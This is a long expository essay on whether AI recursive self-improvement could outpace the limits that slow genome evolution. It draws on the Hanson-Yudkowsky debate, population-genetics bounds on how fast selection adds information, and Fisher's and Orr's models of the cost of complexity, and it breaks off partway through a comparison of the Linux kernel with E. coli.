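# Rate limits on recursive self-improvement: whether software can change faster than genomes, and what follows for AI takeoff

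## The question and the argument behind it

A species changes over thousands of generations, while a programmer can rewrite a program in an afternoon. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that organisms improve slowly because of the way genomes change, and that software is free of those constraints. They conclude that an AI able to work on its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or even hours. Others expect such growth to take years, because AI development has slow steps of its own, such as running long training runs and building chip factories.

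The answer affects how much warning people would get. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI progress could outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments would have to prepare in advance. Their group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the field remains split on whether and when one could happen.

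### Terms

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system helps to build a more capable version or successor, which then does the same. A language model that writes some of the code for training the next model is a modest example, provided the next model does that job better. The process does not require a single program to edit its own files. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies the term whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and even when the gains soon taper off. In this broad sense, the process has begun. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites AI companies' own reports that using AI has sped up their research.

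The *threshold* is the level of ability at which AI can carry on AI research without human researchers. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that roughly indicate how far away it is. In March 2026, the company's AI systems did 1% of its research and development work by themselves, with people supervising only in broad terms; by August, they did 26%. At the threshold, they would do 100% and no longer need supervision. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead places the turning point where a gain in AI's research ability adds more to future research than the growing difficulty of research takes away. That could happen before or after the threshold.

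*Takeoff* is the period in which AI grows from the threshold to far beyond human ability. It is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or more. For example, if an AI passed the threshold in January and outclassed every human expert by April, its takeoff would be fast.

A *rate limit* is anything that bounds how fast a system can improve. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At that pace, a developer that has to finish each training run before starting the next can complete at most four a year, however good its ideas. A *ceiling* bounds how capable a system can become, however long it takes. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly has reached its ceiling, since no later version can play better.

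A *conservative constraint* is a rate limit that arises because most changes to a working system damage it, so existing parts tend to stay. For example, a random change to a gene that every cell needs for copying its DNA is much more likely to kill the organism than to help it, so surviving descendants carry a version close to the old one.

### From Good to the 2008 debate

The idea of a threshold is older than that of a takeoff. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He thought that machines below some critical size could make only simpler ones, but that above it the process could become "explosive".

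The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

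Good's premises yield one better machine, but an explosion needs a long chain of them, so his word "unquestionably" is too strong. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. If a first improvement of 10 points leads to a second of 10, a third of 10 and so on, growth continues without end. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the second outcome an intelligence "fizzle" and treats the size of these returns as the question Good left open. Good's paragraph also gives no timescale, so each step in the chain could take an hour or a decade.

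In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) attached short timescales to the idea, contrasting a slow takeoff of months or years with a "hard takeoff" of weeks or hours. He advised designers to plan for a hard takeoff as a precaution, and he also called an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely course of events.

In 2008 Yudkowsky defended this view in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. Yudkowsky's case rested on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection produces better animals, but those animals almost never improve the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced them. Sex is an exception, because it changed the cycle. Similarly, human knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, but the brains that produce it stay the same.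 An AI that redesigned its own thinking would be the first case in which the process making the improvements was also the thing being improved.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum *m* every year, so total returns after time *t* are *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, earnings are proportional to what has already built up, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky used the example to show that a feedback loop changes the shape of the curve, which makes past growth a poor guide. He did not think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI. He expected such a system to "either flatline or FOOM", and thought only a narrow range of conditions in between would let it grow at a pace people could follow.

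Hanson doubted that a loop of this kind was new, or that it would favour one small project. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart foresaw much of modern computing, yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which a large community of makers and users accumulates over time. He also expected that, in an economy run by software copies of human brains, large efficiency gains would come easily at first and then "quickly get hard to find".

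### The argument in five steps

The case for a fast takeoff from the slowness of evolution runs as follows:

1. Genomes change slowly because of constraints built into how they change.
2. Software lacks these constraints.
3. Past the threshold, an AI can direct changes to itself.
4. No other limit of comparable tightness takes over.
5. So improvement after the threshold will be fast.

This argument is a reconstruction from several authors. Step 3 derives from Good. Steps 1 and 2 draw on Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, where he described natural selection as a search that tries only the immediate neighbours of the present design and can apply only so much selection at once. The clearest source for step 4 is Yudkowsky's 2013 report, in which an AI improves by rewriting its software or by gaining access to more of the world's existing computers, so it doesn't need to wait for new chip factories.

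Step 1 conflates two kinds of constraint. Some are specific to heredity, since a genome can pass on a change only through reproduction, and the changes arise at random. Others, the conservative constraints, come from having many parts that depend on one another, and large programs have those too. Step 2 is plausible if the first kind explains most of the slowness of genomes, but if the second kind does, software may be slow to change for the same reason. The word "software" also covers two different things. An ordinary program consists of instructions that a person can read and edit, whereas a trained model's abilities depend on billions of numbers set by training, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

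The argument depends mostly on step 4, which has to be stronger than the phrase "comparable tightness" suggests. Yudkowsky put the fivefold growth of the hominid brain at around five million years. A process a million times faster would still need five years to do as much, which is a slow takeoff. An AI could escape every constraint on genomes, face no other limit remotely as tight, and still take years. For the conclusion to follow, step 4 must rule out any remaining limit tight enough to stretch growth beyond months.

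Chan and colleagues name four candidates for such a limit. Research may yield less as the easy discoveries run out; experiments need computing power, and training needs data; some tasks may be hard to automate; and some processes, especially training runs, take time. They judge that AI-driven research could overcome all four, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They limit this claim to software because a better AI system can start doing research almost as soon as it exists, while new hardware depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. Ord adds that the time each cycle of self-improvement takes, which most models leave out, strongly affects what kind of growth is possible.

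### Altering, improving and how far improvement can go

Discussions of speed often treat three questions as one: how fast a system can be altered, how fast it can be improved, and how much it can be improved. The opening contrast between a species and a program is about alteration, but the forecast is about improvement.

A small invented case shows how far apart these can be. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 changes to its own code every hour, that one change in 500 helps, and that the only way to find out which is to run a test lasting an hour, one test at a time. It can run 24 tests a day, so it finds a helpful change about once every 21 days. If it learns to write changes ten times as fast, it still finds one every 21 days. What would help is better judgment about which changes to try. If one in 50 of the changes it tested were useful, it would find one roughly every two days. In general,

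rate of improvement = changes tested per day × share that help × average gain from each.

The speed of writing changes does not appear in the formula unless it falls below the speed of testing them.

Real programs show the same gap. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-improving software into types. The lowest, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, is code that modifies itself without necessarily getting better. Their example is the polymorphic virus, a malicious program that rewrites itself as it spreads to evade security software. After thousands of rewrites it is no more capable than at the start. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, does a little better. Applied to its own code, it gains speed once, perhaps by half in Yudkowsky's illustration, and a second pass brings no further gain. Eurisko,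 an early 1980s program that could revise its own rules of thumb, managed several rounds of useful revision before it stalled.

Current AI systems get further than Eurisko did, but many of their self-improvement loops also level off. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises its own answer and then revises it; Zhang and colleagues report that the gains stop after a few rounds. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that revision without reliable information about errors can make answers worse. They also distinguish an agent getting better at its tasks from an improvement in the procedure that improves it, without which the progress isn't recursive.

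None of these systems has passed the threshold, so their failures don't show what would happen beyond it. Yudkowsky himself used the compiler and Eurisko as examples. He argued that they stalled because they could not understand their own design well enough to find the next improvement, and that a system as able as a human researcher could. Hanson replied that the full ability to change oneself need not bring "the wisdom to usefully make such changes". In terms of the formula, they disagree about how quickly the share of helpful changes would rise as the AI became more capable, and whether that rise would outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

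How far a system can improve has little to do with how fast it improves. The compiler reaches its limit in one step, while another system might improve for centuries towards a much higher limit. Yudkowsky granted that physics must set some upper limit, since any computer is finite, but thought it irrelevant to takeoff if it is very high relative to human brains. He also asked why the easy improvements should run out at about the human level rather than far above it. That is a fair objection to anyone who expects AI to stop near human ability, but it gives no reason to expect rapid improvement, because a high upper limit doesn't change any of the limits on speed.

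The distinction between change and improvement also applies to genomes. Nearly every birth brings new mutations, but helpful changes take thousands of generations to accumulate. A fair comparison has to look at how fast software and genomes improve.

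## How fast natural selection can add information to a genome

Natural selection works with very little feedback. An animal that dies young leaves no record of which gene was responsible, and one that breeds passes on bad genes along with good ones. If this alone makes evolution slow, then heredity is the cause, as stated in step 1 of the argument, and software doesn't have the same problem. Since 1961, several researchers have tried to calculate the most information that selection can add to a genome in one generation. The best-known answer is about one bit, which would mean that evolution has to be slow, but this limit holds only under restrictive assumptions.

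### Bits of selection

A bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities. Suppose two parents have 16 offspring, of which two survive to breed, so that the population stays the same size. Reducing 16 to two takes three halvings, so selection can add at most 3 bits per generation. In general, if each pair has *n* offspring, the limit is log₂(*n*/2) bits. This is 1 bit for four offspring and zero for two, because then both must survive.

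Real selection adds information more slowly than the maximum rate, since many deaths have nothing to do with genes. Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the rate for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, which all the genes under selection have to share. Suppose one variant gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more. An animal with only the first will usually outbreed an animal with only the second, so the stronger variant hinders the spread of the weaker one.

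The meaning of "information in a genome" is less obvious, because DNA shaped by chance takes up as much room as DNA shaped by selection. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), the computer scientist Chris Watkins suggests a definition through a thought experiment. A geneticist in prison breeds fruit flies for many generations and then releases them. A colleague outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The geneticist cannot edit DNA and can send a message only by choosing which flies breed. The most information the geneticist could send this way is the most that selection can put into the genome. Each site in the DNA holds one of four bases, so it can carry at most 2 bits, or 1 bit if selection is choosing between only two versions.

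### What copying errors use up

Part of selection's limited capacity must go to preserving information already in the genome. Copying errors introduce harmful mutations in every generation, and the genome decays unless selection removes them as fast as they arrive. Biologists call the loss of fitness from these mutations the *mutation load*.

Removing a mild mutation takes about as much selection as removing a severe one, because each causes about one death on average. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will on average pass through about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death, whereas a lethal mutation disappears with its first carrier. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the combined effect of harmful mutations on a population in 1937. If newborns carry an average of *U* new harmful mutations each, and genes act independently, the average fitness of a large population falls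 to *e*^(−*U*) of what it would be without mutation. One new harmful mutation per newborn would cut it to 37%. According to *On the evolution of recombination and meiosis*, neither recombination (the shuffling of the parents' genes in sexual reproduction) nor interaction between genes changes this result alone, but the two together can.

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors also limit how long a useful genome can be. Watkins gives a short derivation. If each site has a chance *u* of being copied wrongly, and *L* sites must all be right, a copy is perfect with probability about *e*^(−*Lu*). If selection discards half the copies each generation, it can keep the whole population perfect only while at least half the copies are perfect. So *L* cannot exceed ln 2/*u*, or about 0.7/*u*. The limit is about 69 sites at one error per 100 sites, and about 69 million at the mammalian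 rate of roughly one error per 100 million.

Beyond this limit, known as the *error threshold*, errors build up faster than selection can remove them. Eigen was interested in the origin of life, where the first replicating molecules had to be short because they would have copied themselves inaccurately. The error threshold limits how much information a genome can hold, while the budget of bits limits how fast selection can add it. The two are connected because selection used to remove errors can't also be used to add new information.

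### From one bit to thousands

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the first estimate of the rate, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome is to arise by chance. On this measure, a gene variant that starts at frequency *p* and takes over the population adds log₂(1/*p*) bits. Until the variant takes over, the population loses some fitness because many individuals carry the worse version. Summed over generations, this loss is about ln(1/*p*), a standard result that the geneticists Nick Barton and Tiago Paixão list in *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* (2013). Dividing the gain by the loss gives about 1.44 bits per unit of lost fitness. Kimura took the loss to be 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation.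 He estimated that animals had accumulated around 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago.

In 1995 Robert Worden published a limit that covered sexual reproduction as well. He counted only expressed information, meaning information that shows in an organism's body or behaviour. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, and another if the spread of its body weights narrows from 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg. His limit on the total was log₂(*n*/2), as in the litter calculation, which is typically a few bits per generation. A single part of the body, such as the brain, could gain only a small fraction of a bit per generation. The limit applies to long-run averages, and gains can exceed it for a short time. For example, if a mutation had switched off a mole's eyes but the genes for building them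 were still intact, a second mutation could switch them back on and restore a great deal of expressed information within a few generations.

Four years later the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains roughly 1 bit per generation when mutation is the only source of variety, much as Kimura and Worden would expect, but on the order of √*G* bits when recombination supplies the variety.

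Suppose a genome has *G* = 100 million sites, and every site starts at random. Individuals then have 50 million good sites on average, with a standard deviation of ½√*G*, or 5,000. The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors have about 4,000 more good sites on average than the population they came from. Their offspring inherit this higher average. Recombination reshuffles the parents' sites, so the offspring also vary almost as much as the previous generation did before selection, and selection can repeat the gain. Without recombination, offspring would be near-copies of their parents, and the variation would soon run out.

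Selection slows as good versions become common, because less variation remains. Even with this slowdown, the population would get every site right in about 20,000 generations, as long as it was large enough not to lose good versions by chance. At one site per generation, the remaining 50 million sites would take 50 million generations.

### Whether fitness adds up

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022), Worden objected, among other things, that MacKay never properly defined information. The objection is fair, because a good site is not the same as a bit, but MacKay's result holds under a stricter definition. After the first generation of selection, the chance that any given site is good has risen only from 50% to 50.004%, and by the measure in Watkins's thought experiment, the entire genome has gained about half a bit. Later gains are much larger. A genome with all 100 million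 sites right holds 100 million bits, which over 20,000 generations averages 5,000 bits per generation.

Worden's main objection is to MacKay's assumption that fitness is a sum of the genes' effects. A protein works only if it folds correctly, which depends on its whole sequence of amino acids. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes. He therefore thinks fitness is "at the very least" a product of the genes' effects, so it is zero if any one factor is zero. He considers the assumption so unrealistic that MacKay's model applies to no living species.

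Multiplying the effects of genes instead of adding them changes little in MacKay's model, where survival depends only on who ranks in the top half. Multiplying positive numbers ranks individuals in the same order as adding their logarithms. Changes that help only in combination are a bigger problem for the model. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) extends it to sites that come in pairs, where a pair scores only if its two sites match. By its equations, a large population in which both versions of each site are equally common makes no lasting progress. Selection raises the share of matching pairs above half, but recombination breaks up enough of them to bring it back to half. Progress can begin only where chance has already made one version more common.

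So the speed of evolution depends on how often genes interact in this way. Models that simply add up the effects of genes work quite well for variation that already exists within a population. Barton (2022), in *The "New Synthesis"*, reports that artificial selection on almost any trait produces a steady response, which lasts for at least hundreds of generations if the population is large enough. Cattle breeders now predict an animal's value by adding up small estimated effects from across its genome, and this has doubled the rate at which average milk yield rises. These results are hard to reconcile with Worden's view that additive models are irrelevant to real species. But cattle breeders are mostly reshuffling existing variants. Barton doubts that the additive model holds over evolutionary timescales, and it is little help in estimating how long a new organ takes to evolve.

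Worden also considers a fish that needs 40 bits of new design to sense electric fields, an ability that would increase its number of offspring by 20%. The chance that all 40 bits come together at random is about one in a trillion, so the trait has to evolve in stages. Worden assumes ten stages of 4 bits, each worth a 2% advantage. At each stage, one fish in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and this variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half of the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could not think of a way for sex to speed up the spread of an existing variant.

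The calculation assumes that each stage can spread only after the one before it, which holds if each stage is useless without its predecessor. If the stages are useful independently, recombination lets all ten spread at once, and the rate rises to about 0.3 bits per generation. With hundreds of independent traits, it could rise much further. Worden's example therefore shows that a trait whose parts depend on one another evolves slowly, which is a weaker conclusion than that the whole genome has a speed limit.

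### Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte bound

Yudkowsky's 2007 post used the limit of 1 bit per generation to calculate how much useful information a mammal's genome could hold. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million bases per generation. If removing each mutation takes one death, he reasoned, 1 bit of selection can protect about 100 million bases. At 2 bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. Since the human genome has about 3 billion bases, nearly all of it would have to be junk.

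Yudkowsky wrote a short simulation to check his argument, in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. The simulation did not reproduce the bound, according to an addendum to the post. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote it and found that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not with the inverse as Yudkowsky's argument implied.

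A later summary on the forum LessWrong explains the mistake. Even if removing a mutation requires a death, one death can remove many mutations. Recombination gathers harmful mutations into some individuals and leaves others with relatively few, and selection then removes the worst-affected individuals. In a genome of *L* useful sites, the fitter and less fit halves of the population typically differ by around √*L* mutations, so discarding the less fit half removes roughly that many. New mutations arise at a rate of *uL*. Removal and mutation balance when *L* is about 1/*u*², which for mammals is 10¹⁶ sites, millions of times more than the genome contains.

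Watkins derived the same inverse-square rule mathematically. With one error per 1,000 sites, his formula allows a sexual population to maintain about 115,000 bits, compared with about 690 at Eigen's threshold. The larger figure requires a very long genome in which most sites are right only slightly more often than chance. Asexual populations can maintain far less, because the amount grows only with the logarithm of population size. His model somewhat overstates the advantage of sex, because it lets each offspring draw its genes from the entire population. He also ran simulations with two parents per offspring, which lowered the totals but still left a large gap at low mutation rates.

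Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept the belief behind it, writing that "we don't actually see species gaining thousands of bits per generation". That is a reasonable observation about the history of life, but it cannot show that selection sets the pace. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson separately objected that selection might supply only a few bits while many more bases come to matter, because the chosen bits interact with the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that 1 bit per generation does not limit how many bases can change. For example, a gene can duplicate in one step, and the spare copy can then take on a new function.

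### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that explains why the earlier answers differ so much:

Δ*D* ≤ *kN*⟨*C*⟩

- Δ*D* is the information gained in one generation, in bits. *D* itself measures how far selection has shifted the probabilities of the population's possible genetic states away from what mutation and chance alone would produce.
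- *N* is the number of individuals in the population.
- *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. So *kN* is the number of times per generation that selection influences who becomes a parent.
- *C* is the *cost of selection*, the variation in reproductive success that selection uses up to change or maintain a genome. The brackets mean an average over all the states the population might be in.

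The cost is *C* = Σ *x*ŵ log₂ ŵ, where the sum runs over all genotypes, *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype, and ŵ is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If all genotypes have the same expected number of offspring, every ŵ is 1 and the cost is zero. If half of the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, the cost is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Animals can have only a limited number of young, so *C* can never be very large.

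Kimura and Worden had in effect limited the gain to *C*. The new bound is *N* times higher, because each choice of a parent is a separate event that can add information. In a population of 10,000, a limit of one bit becomes 10,000 bits, or 20,000 with sexual reproduction. A population approaches this limit only when selection at each site is weak.

In a population of 100, a useful variant carried by one individual has one chance in 100 of eventually taking over without selection. If selection is so strong that only the carrier reproduces, the variant takes over at once, which adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The carrier has 100 times the average number of offspring, so the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, and the population gains one bit of information per bit of cost. All 100 offspring have the same parent, so after the first choice of parent, the other 99 add no information.

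If the variant gives only a slight advantage, its fate is still mostly luck, and selection makes it only a little more likely to take over. This adds much less information, but the cost falls even faster, because weak selection only slightly changes the odds of the outcome, while strong selection forces the variant along one particular path to success. As the advantage shrinks, the information gained per unit of cost approaches *N* bits, here 100. A single site gains almost nothing this way, so a population benefits only if selection acts on a great many sites at once. Kimura and Worden used models that left out chance, in which only the high-cost kind of selection appears.

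Hledík and colleagues simulated the many-site case with 40 individuals and 1,000 sites. At each site, a good version raised fitness by 1%, and mutation flipped one site in 2,000 per generation. After starting from random genomes and settling, the population maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per site. That is equivalent to having the good version at each site about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Maintaining this information took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Keeping 88 sites permanently correct by strong selection would take about 50 times as much.

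The 88 bits measure how much information the population could maintain, not how fast it gained it. Hledík and colleagues found no general bound on maintenance and leave that as an open problem. To illustrate their bound on speed, they calculate that a sexual species such as humans, with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of only 0.03 bits, could gain up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, it could fill a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this ever happened, since some selection is strong and therefore has a high cost, and selection that changes direction reverses earlier gains.

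Recombination matters as much in Barton's analysis as in MacKay's. Barton explains that the possible rate of information gain rises in proportion to population size in a sexual species, but only with the logarithm of population size in an asexual one. Without recombination, selection cannot keep a good variant while removing a bad one beside it, and two good variants in different individuals compete instead of combining.

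The mathematics of survival does not require evolution to be as slow as Worden and Yudkowsky thought. If species gain only about one bit per generation, something else must be limiting them. Helpful mutations may be rare, or most selection may go toward removing harmful ones. Genes may also depend on one another so heavily that few changes are safe, which would explain why the most important genes hardly change. Software can have interdependent parts too, so the mathematics is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thought that software can avoid whatever slows genomes down.

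### Evolution inside a computer

Programmers have used artificial selection for decades. An *evolutionary algorithm* creates a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the rest. Barton and Paixão point out that the same theory covers both organisms and these programs, so we can use it to see which limits a computer removes.

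Step 2 of the argument is right that software escapes several limits of biological heredity. A computer can copy a candidate without error, so it has no mutation load or error threshold unless the programmer chooses to have them. It can keep the best candidate indefinitely, whereas even the fittest animal dies. It can also combine more than two parents and make as many offspring as it can test.

An algorithm that finds out only whether each of 1,000 candidates passed or failed still receives at most 1,000 bits. For such algorithms, Hledík and colleagues count population size as a use of resources, since every candidate needs a test. They also warn against selecting too harshly, because keeping only the very best candidates brings quick progress at first but destroys the variety that later progress depends on.

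Barton and Paixão calculated how much, at most, such an algorithm can improve a trait that depends on many small effects, given a fixed number of tests. The maximum improvement grows with the square root of the number of tests, so ten times the improvement takes 100 times the tests. This is because a larger population has more variety and can keep improving for longer, so both the number of candidates per round and the number of worthwhile rounds rise with its size. The extra tests matter a great deal if each one means training a large AI model, though they may not if a test lasts a millisecond.

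An AI researcher can also escape this limit, but only by using more information than whether each variant survives. A programmer who reads an error message learns where the fault is, not just that there is one, and knowledge from earlier work can rule out most bad ideas before anyone tests them. If a developer completed four training runs in a year and learned only whether each new model beat the old one, it would gain at most 4 bits, however fast it could rewrite its code. Those bits could still be valuable, because the bound doesn't limit how much a design improves when a single yes-or-no answer settles the choice between a poor option and a much better one.

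## Why the core of a genome is conserved, and how software compares

Yeast and humans last shared an ancestor about 1.5 billion years ago, yet both use the same chemical reactions to turn pyruvate, a product of sugar, into acetyl-CoA, which cells need for energy and growth. In *Measuring the Evolutionary Rewiring of Biological Networks*, Shou, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2011) report that the enzymes that carry out such reactions have changed more than the reactions themselves. They compared seven kinds of network in the cells of species from yeast to humans. The network of metabolic reactions changed most slowly, and the network that determines which genes switch others on and off changed fastest.

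All of these networks belong to the same organisms, so a shortage of selection cannot explain this pattern. Some parts of a genome are much harder to change than others. This is the conservative constraint in step 1 of the argument, and large programs might share it.

### Why some genes can hardly change

Many genes affect several traits, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. For example, one gene variant makes cats entirely white and often deaf, because the inner ear needs the same kind of pigment cell as the coat. The more traits a gene affects, the more likely a change that improves one is to harm another.

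Biologists can measure how strongly selection conserves a gene by comparing mutations that alter the protein it encodes with silent mutations, which don't. Silent mutations build up at roughly the rate of copying errors. If mutations that alter the protein build up only a tenth as fast, selection has probably removed about nine in ten of them. Hudson and Conant applied this measure to mammalian enzymes in *Expression level, cellular compartment and metabolic network position*. They found that how strongly selection conserves an enzyme depends on its position in the metabolic network, but also on how much of it cells make and where in the cell it works. Earlier work had also linked network position to conservation, though the link was often weak and sometimes absent. The number of connections a gene has is therefore only a rough guide to how freely the gene can change.

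Every intermediate form in evolution also has to survive. Suppose two mutations would be useful together, but each is lethal alone. At one copying error per 100 million bases, both would appear in the same newborn only about once in 10¹⁶ births. A programmer can make both changes before running the program.

For the same reason, evolution cannot discard a design and start again. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in the giraffe's fish ancestors, which had no neck. As necks grew, the nerve could always lengthen slightly, but moving it to the other side of the artery would have required an animal that could survive the change.

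The genetic code is an extreme case of conservation. Cells read DNA in three-letter words, and almost all species give these words the same meanings, because changing the meaning of one word would alter thousands of proteins at once. In *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome* (2019), Fredens and colleagues built a bacterium that does without three of the 64 words by replacing them with synonyms at more than 18,000 places. It survived but grew more slowly. Hardly any of the replacements is useful by itself, so natural selection would have been unlikely to produce this design. The engineers could make them all because they were working towards a finished design.

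### The cost of complexity

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a mathematical reason why complex organisms should be hard to improve. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, such as leg length or blood pressure. One point is the best possible combination of traits, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction.

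If the organism is at distance *d* from the best point, and a mutation moves it a distance *r* at an angle *θ* to the direct route, then

new distance² = *d*² − 2*dr* cos *θ* + *r*².

The mutation helps only if cos *θ* is greater than *r*/2*d*. With one trait, there are only two directions, and a small mutation has an even chance of going the right way. With many traits, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the direct route, because most of the movement goes into traits that were already about right. The typical size of cos *θ* is about 1/√*n* for *n* traits, so the chance that a mutation helps is approximately

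1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its average.

In *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* (2000), the geneticist H. Allen Orr calculated that complexity slows adaptation more than Fisher had suggested. In a complex organism, fewer mutations help, and the helpful ones bring smaller gains. A mutation with a small advantage is also more likely to disappear by chance while it is still rare. Together, these effects reduce the rate of adaptation at least in proportion to the number of traits, so doubling the traits at least halves the rate.

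The table gives an example in which each mutation moves the organism a fifth of its distance from the best point.

| Number of traits | Mutations that help | Speed of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | 1/11 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 1/580 |

Smaller mutations are more likely to be beneficial. If they were a tenth of the size, 42% would help the organism with 400 traits, but each would help only slightly, and chance would eliminate most of them.

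The model bears directly on step 2 because its penalty arises only when traits are linked, so that one change disturbs many of them, and changes come in random directions. Large programs have linked parts too, but changes to them don't have to be random. A designer who knew the direct route could close a fifth of the distance in one step, with 400 traits as easily as with 25. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, works a little like this. It calculates which small adjustment to all of the network's numbers together would most reduce its errors on the training data. AI researchers choosing between new designs have no such calculation, so their guesses fall somewhere between random mutation and the direct route. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much an AI system could improve on those guesses.

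### Changing everything else

Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects every trait, but real mutations do not. In *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the "cost of complexity"*, Günter Wagner and colleagues (2008) tested this assumption by looking for regions of DNA that influence the skeleton in mice. They found that most regions affected only a small subset of the measured traits. Regions that affected more traits also had larger effects on each one, whereas Orr's calculation assumes a fixed total effect, so that a mutation affecting more traits has a smaller effect on each. They concluded that higher organisms do not have a "cost of complexity".

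That conclusion may go too far, because dividing an organism into independent parts, or *modules*, speeds up adaptation only when the organism needs to change some parts and keep the rest. Suppose the 400 traits in the table form 16 modules of 25, and a change in climate has made one module unsuitable. Only one mutation in 16 affects that module, but 31% of those help, and they help more than they would without modules. By Orr's method, the organism adapts about 36 times faster as a result. If all 16 modules are equally unsuitable, there is no gain.

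The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argued in *Evolvability* (1998) that a conserved core can make other changes easier. Animals build very different bodies from much the same cellular machinery by using it at different times, in different places and in different amounts. Because the machinery is reliable, a small change in when or where it operates can produce a working new structure without changing the machinery itself.

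Gene duplication is another way around the problem, because it leaves a spare copy free to change. In 2004 the biologists Sarah Teichmann and Madan Babu looked for related genes in the regulatory networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. Duplication followed by divergence could account for up to 90% of the interactions in such networks, according to The Scientist's *Copies key for gene networks*. *E. coli* also tolerated about 95% of the new links that biologists added between its regulatory genes, including some that changed what controls its most connected regulator.

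A fixed core does not stop the rest of an organism from changing, so it cannot by itself explain why evolution is slow. Similarly, AI progress would not have to be slow just because the oldest code in a system was too risky to change. Developers could still improve the system by building on that code or by combining the system's parts differently. The old code would limit progress only if a large improvement required changing it.

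### Linux and *E. coli*

Programmers, however, may be able to change the core. Yan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* by comparing the regulatory network of *E. coli* with the kernel of Linux, the central program of a widely used operating system. They matched genes with functions, named pieces of code that each do one task. One gene can switch another on or off, and one function can *call* another, or make it run. A program's *call graph* is the map of all its calls.

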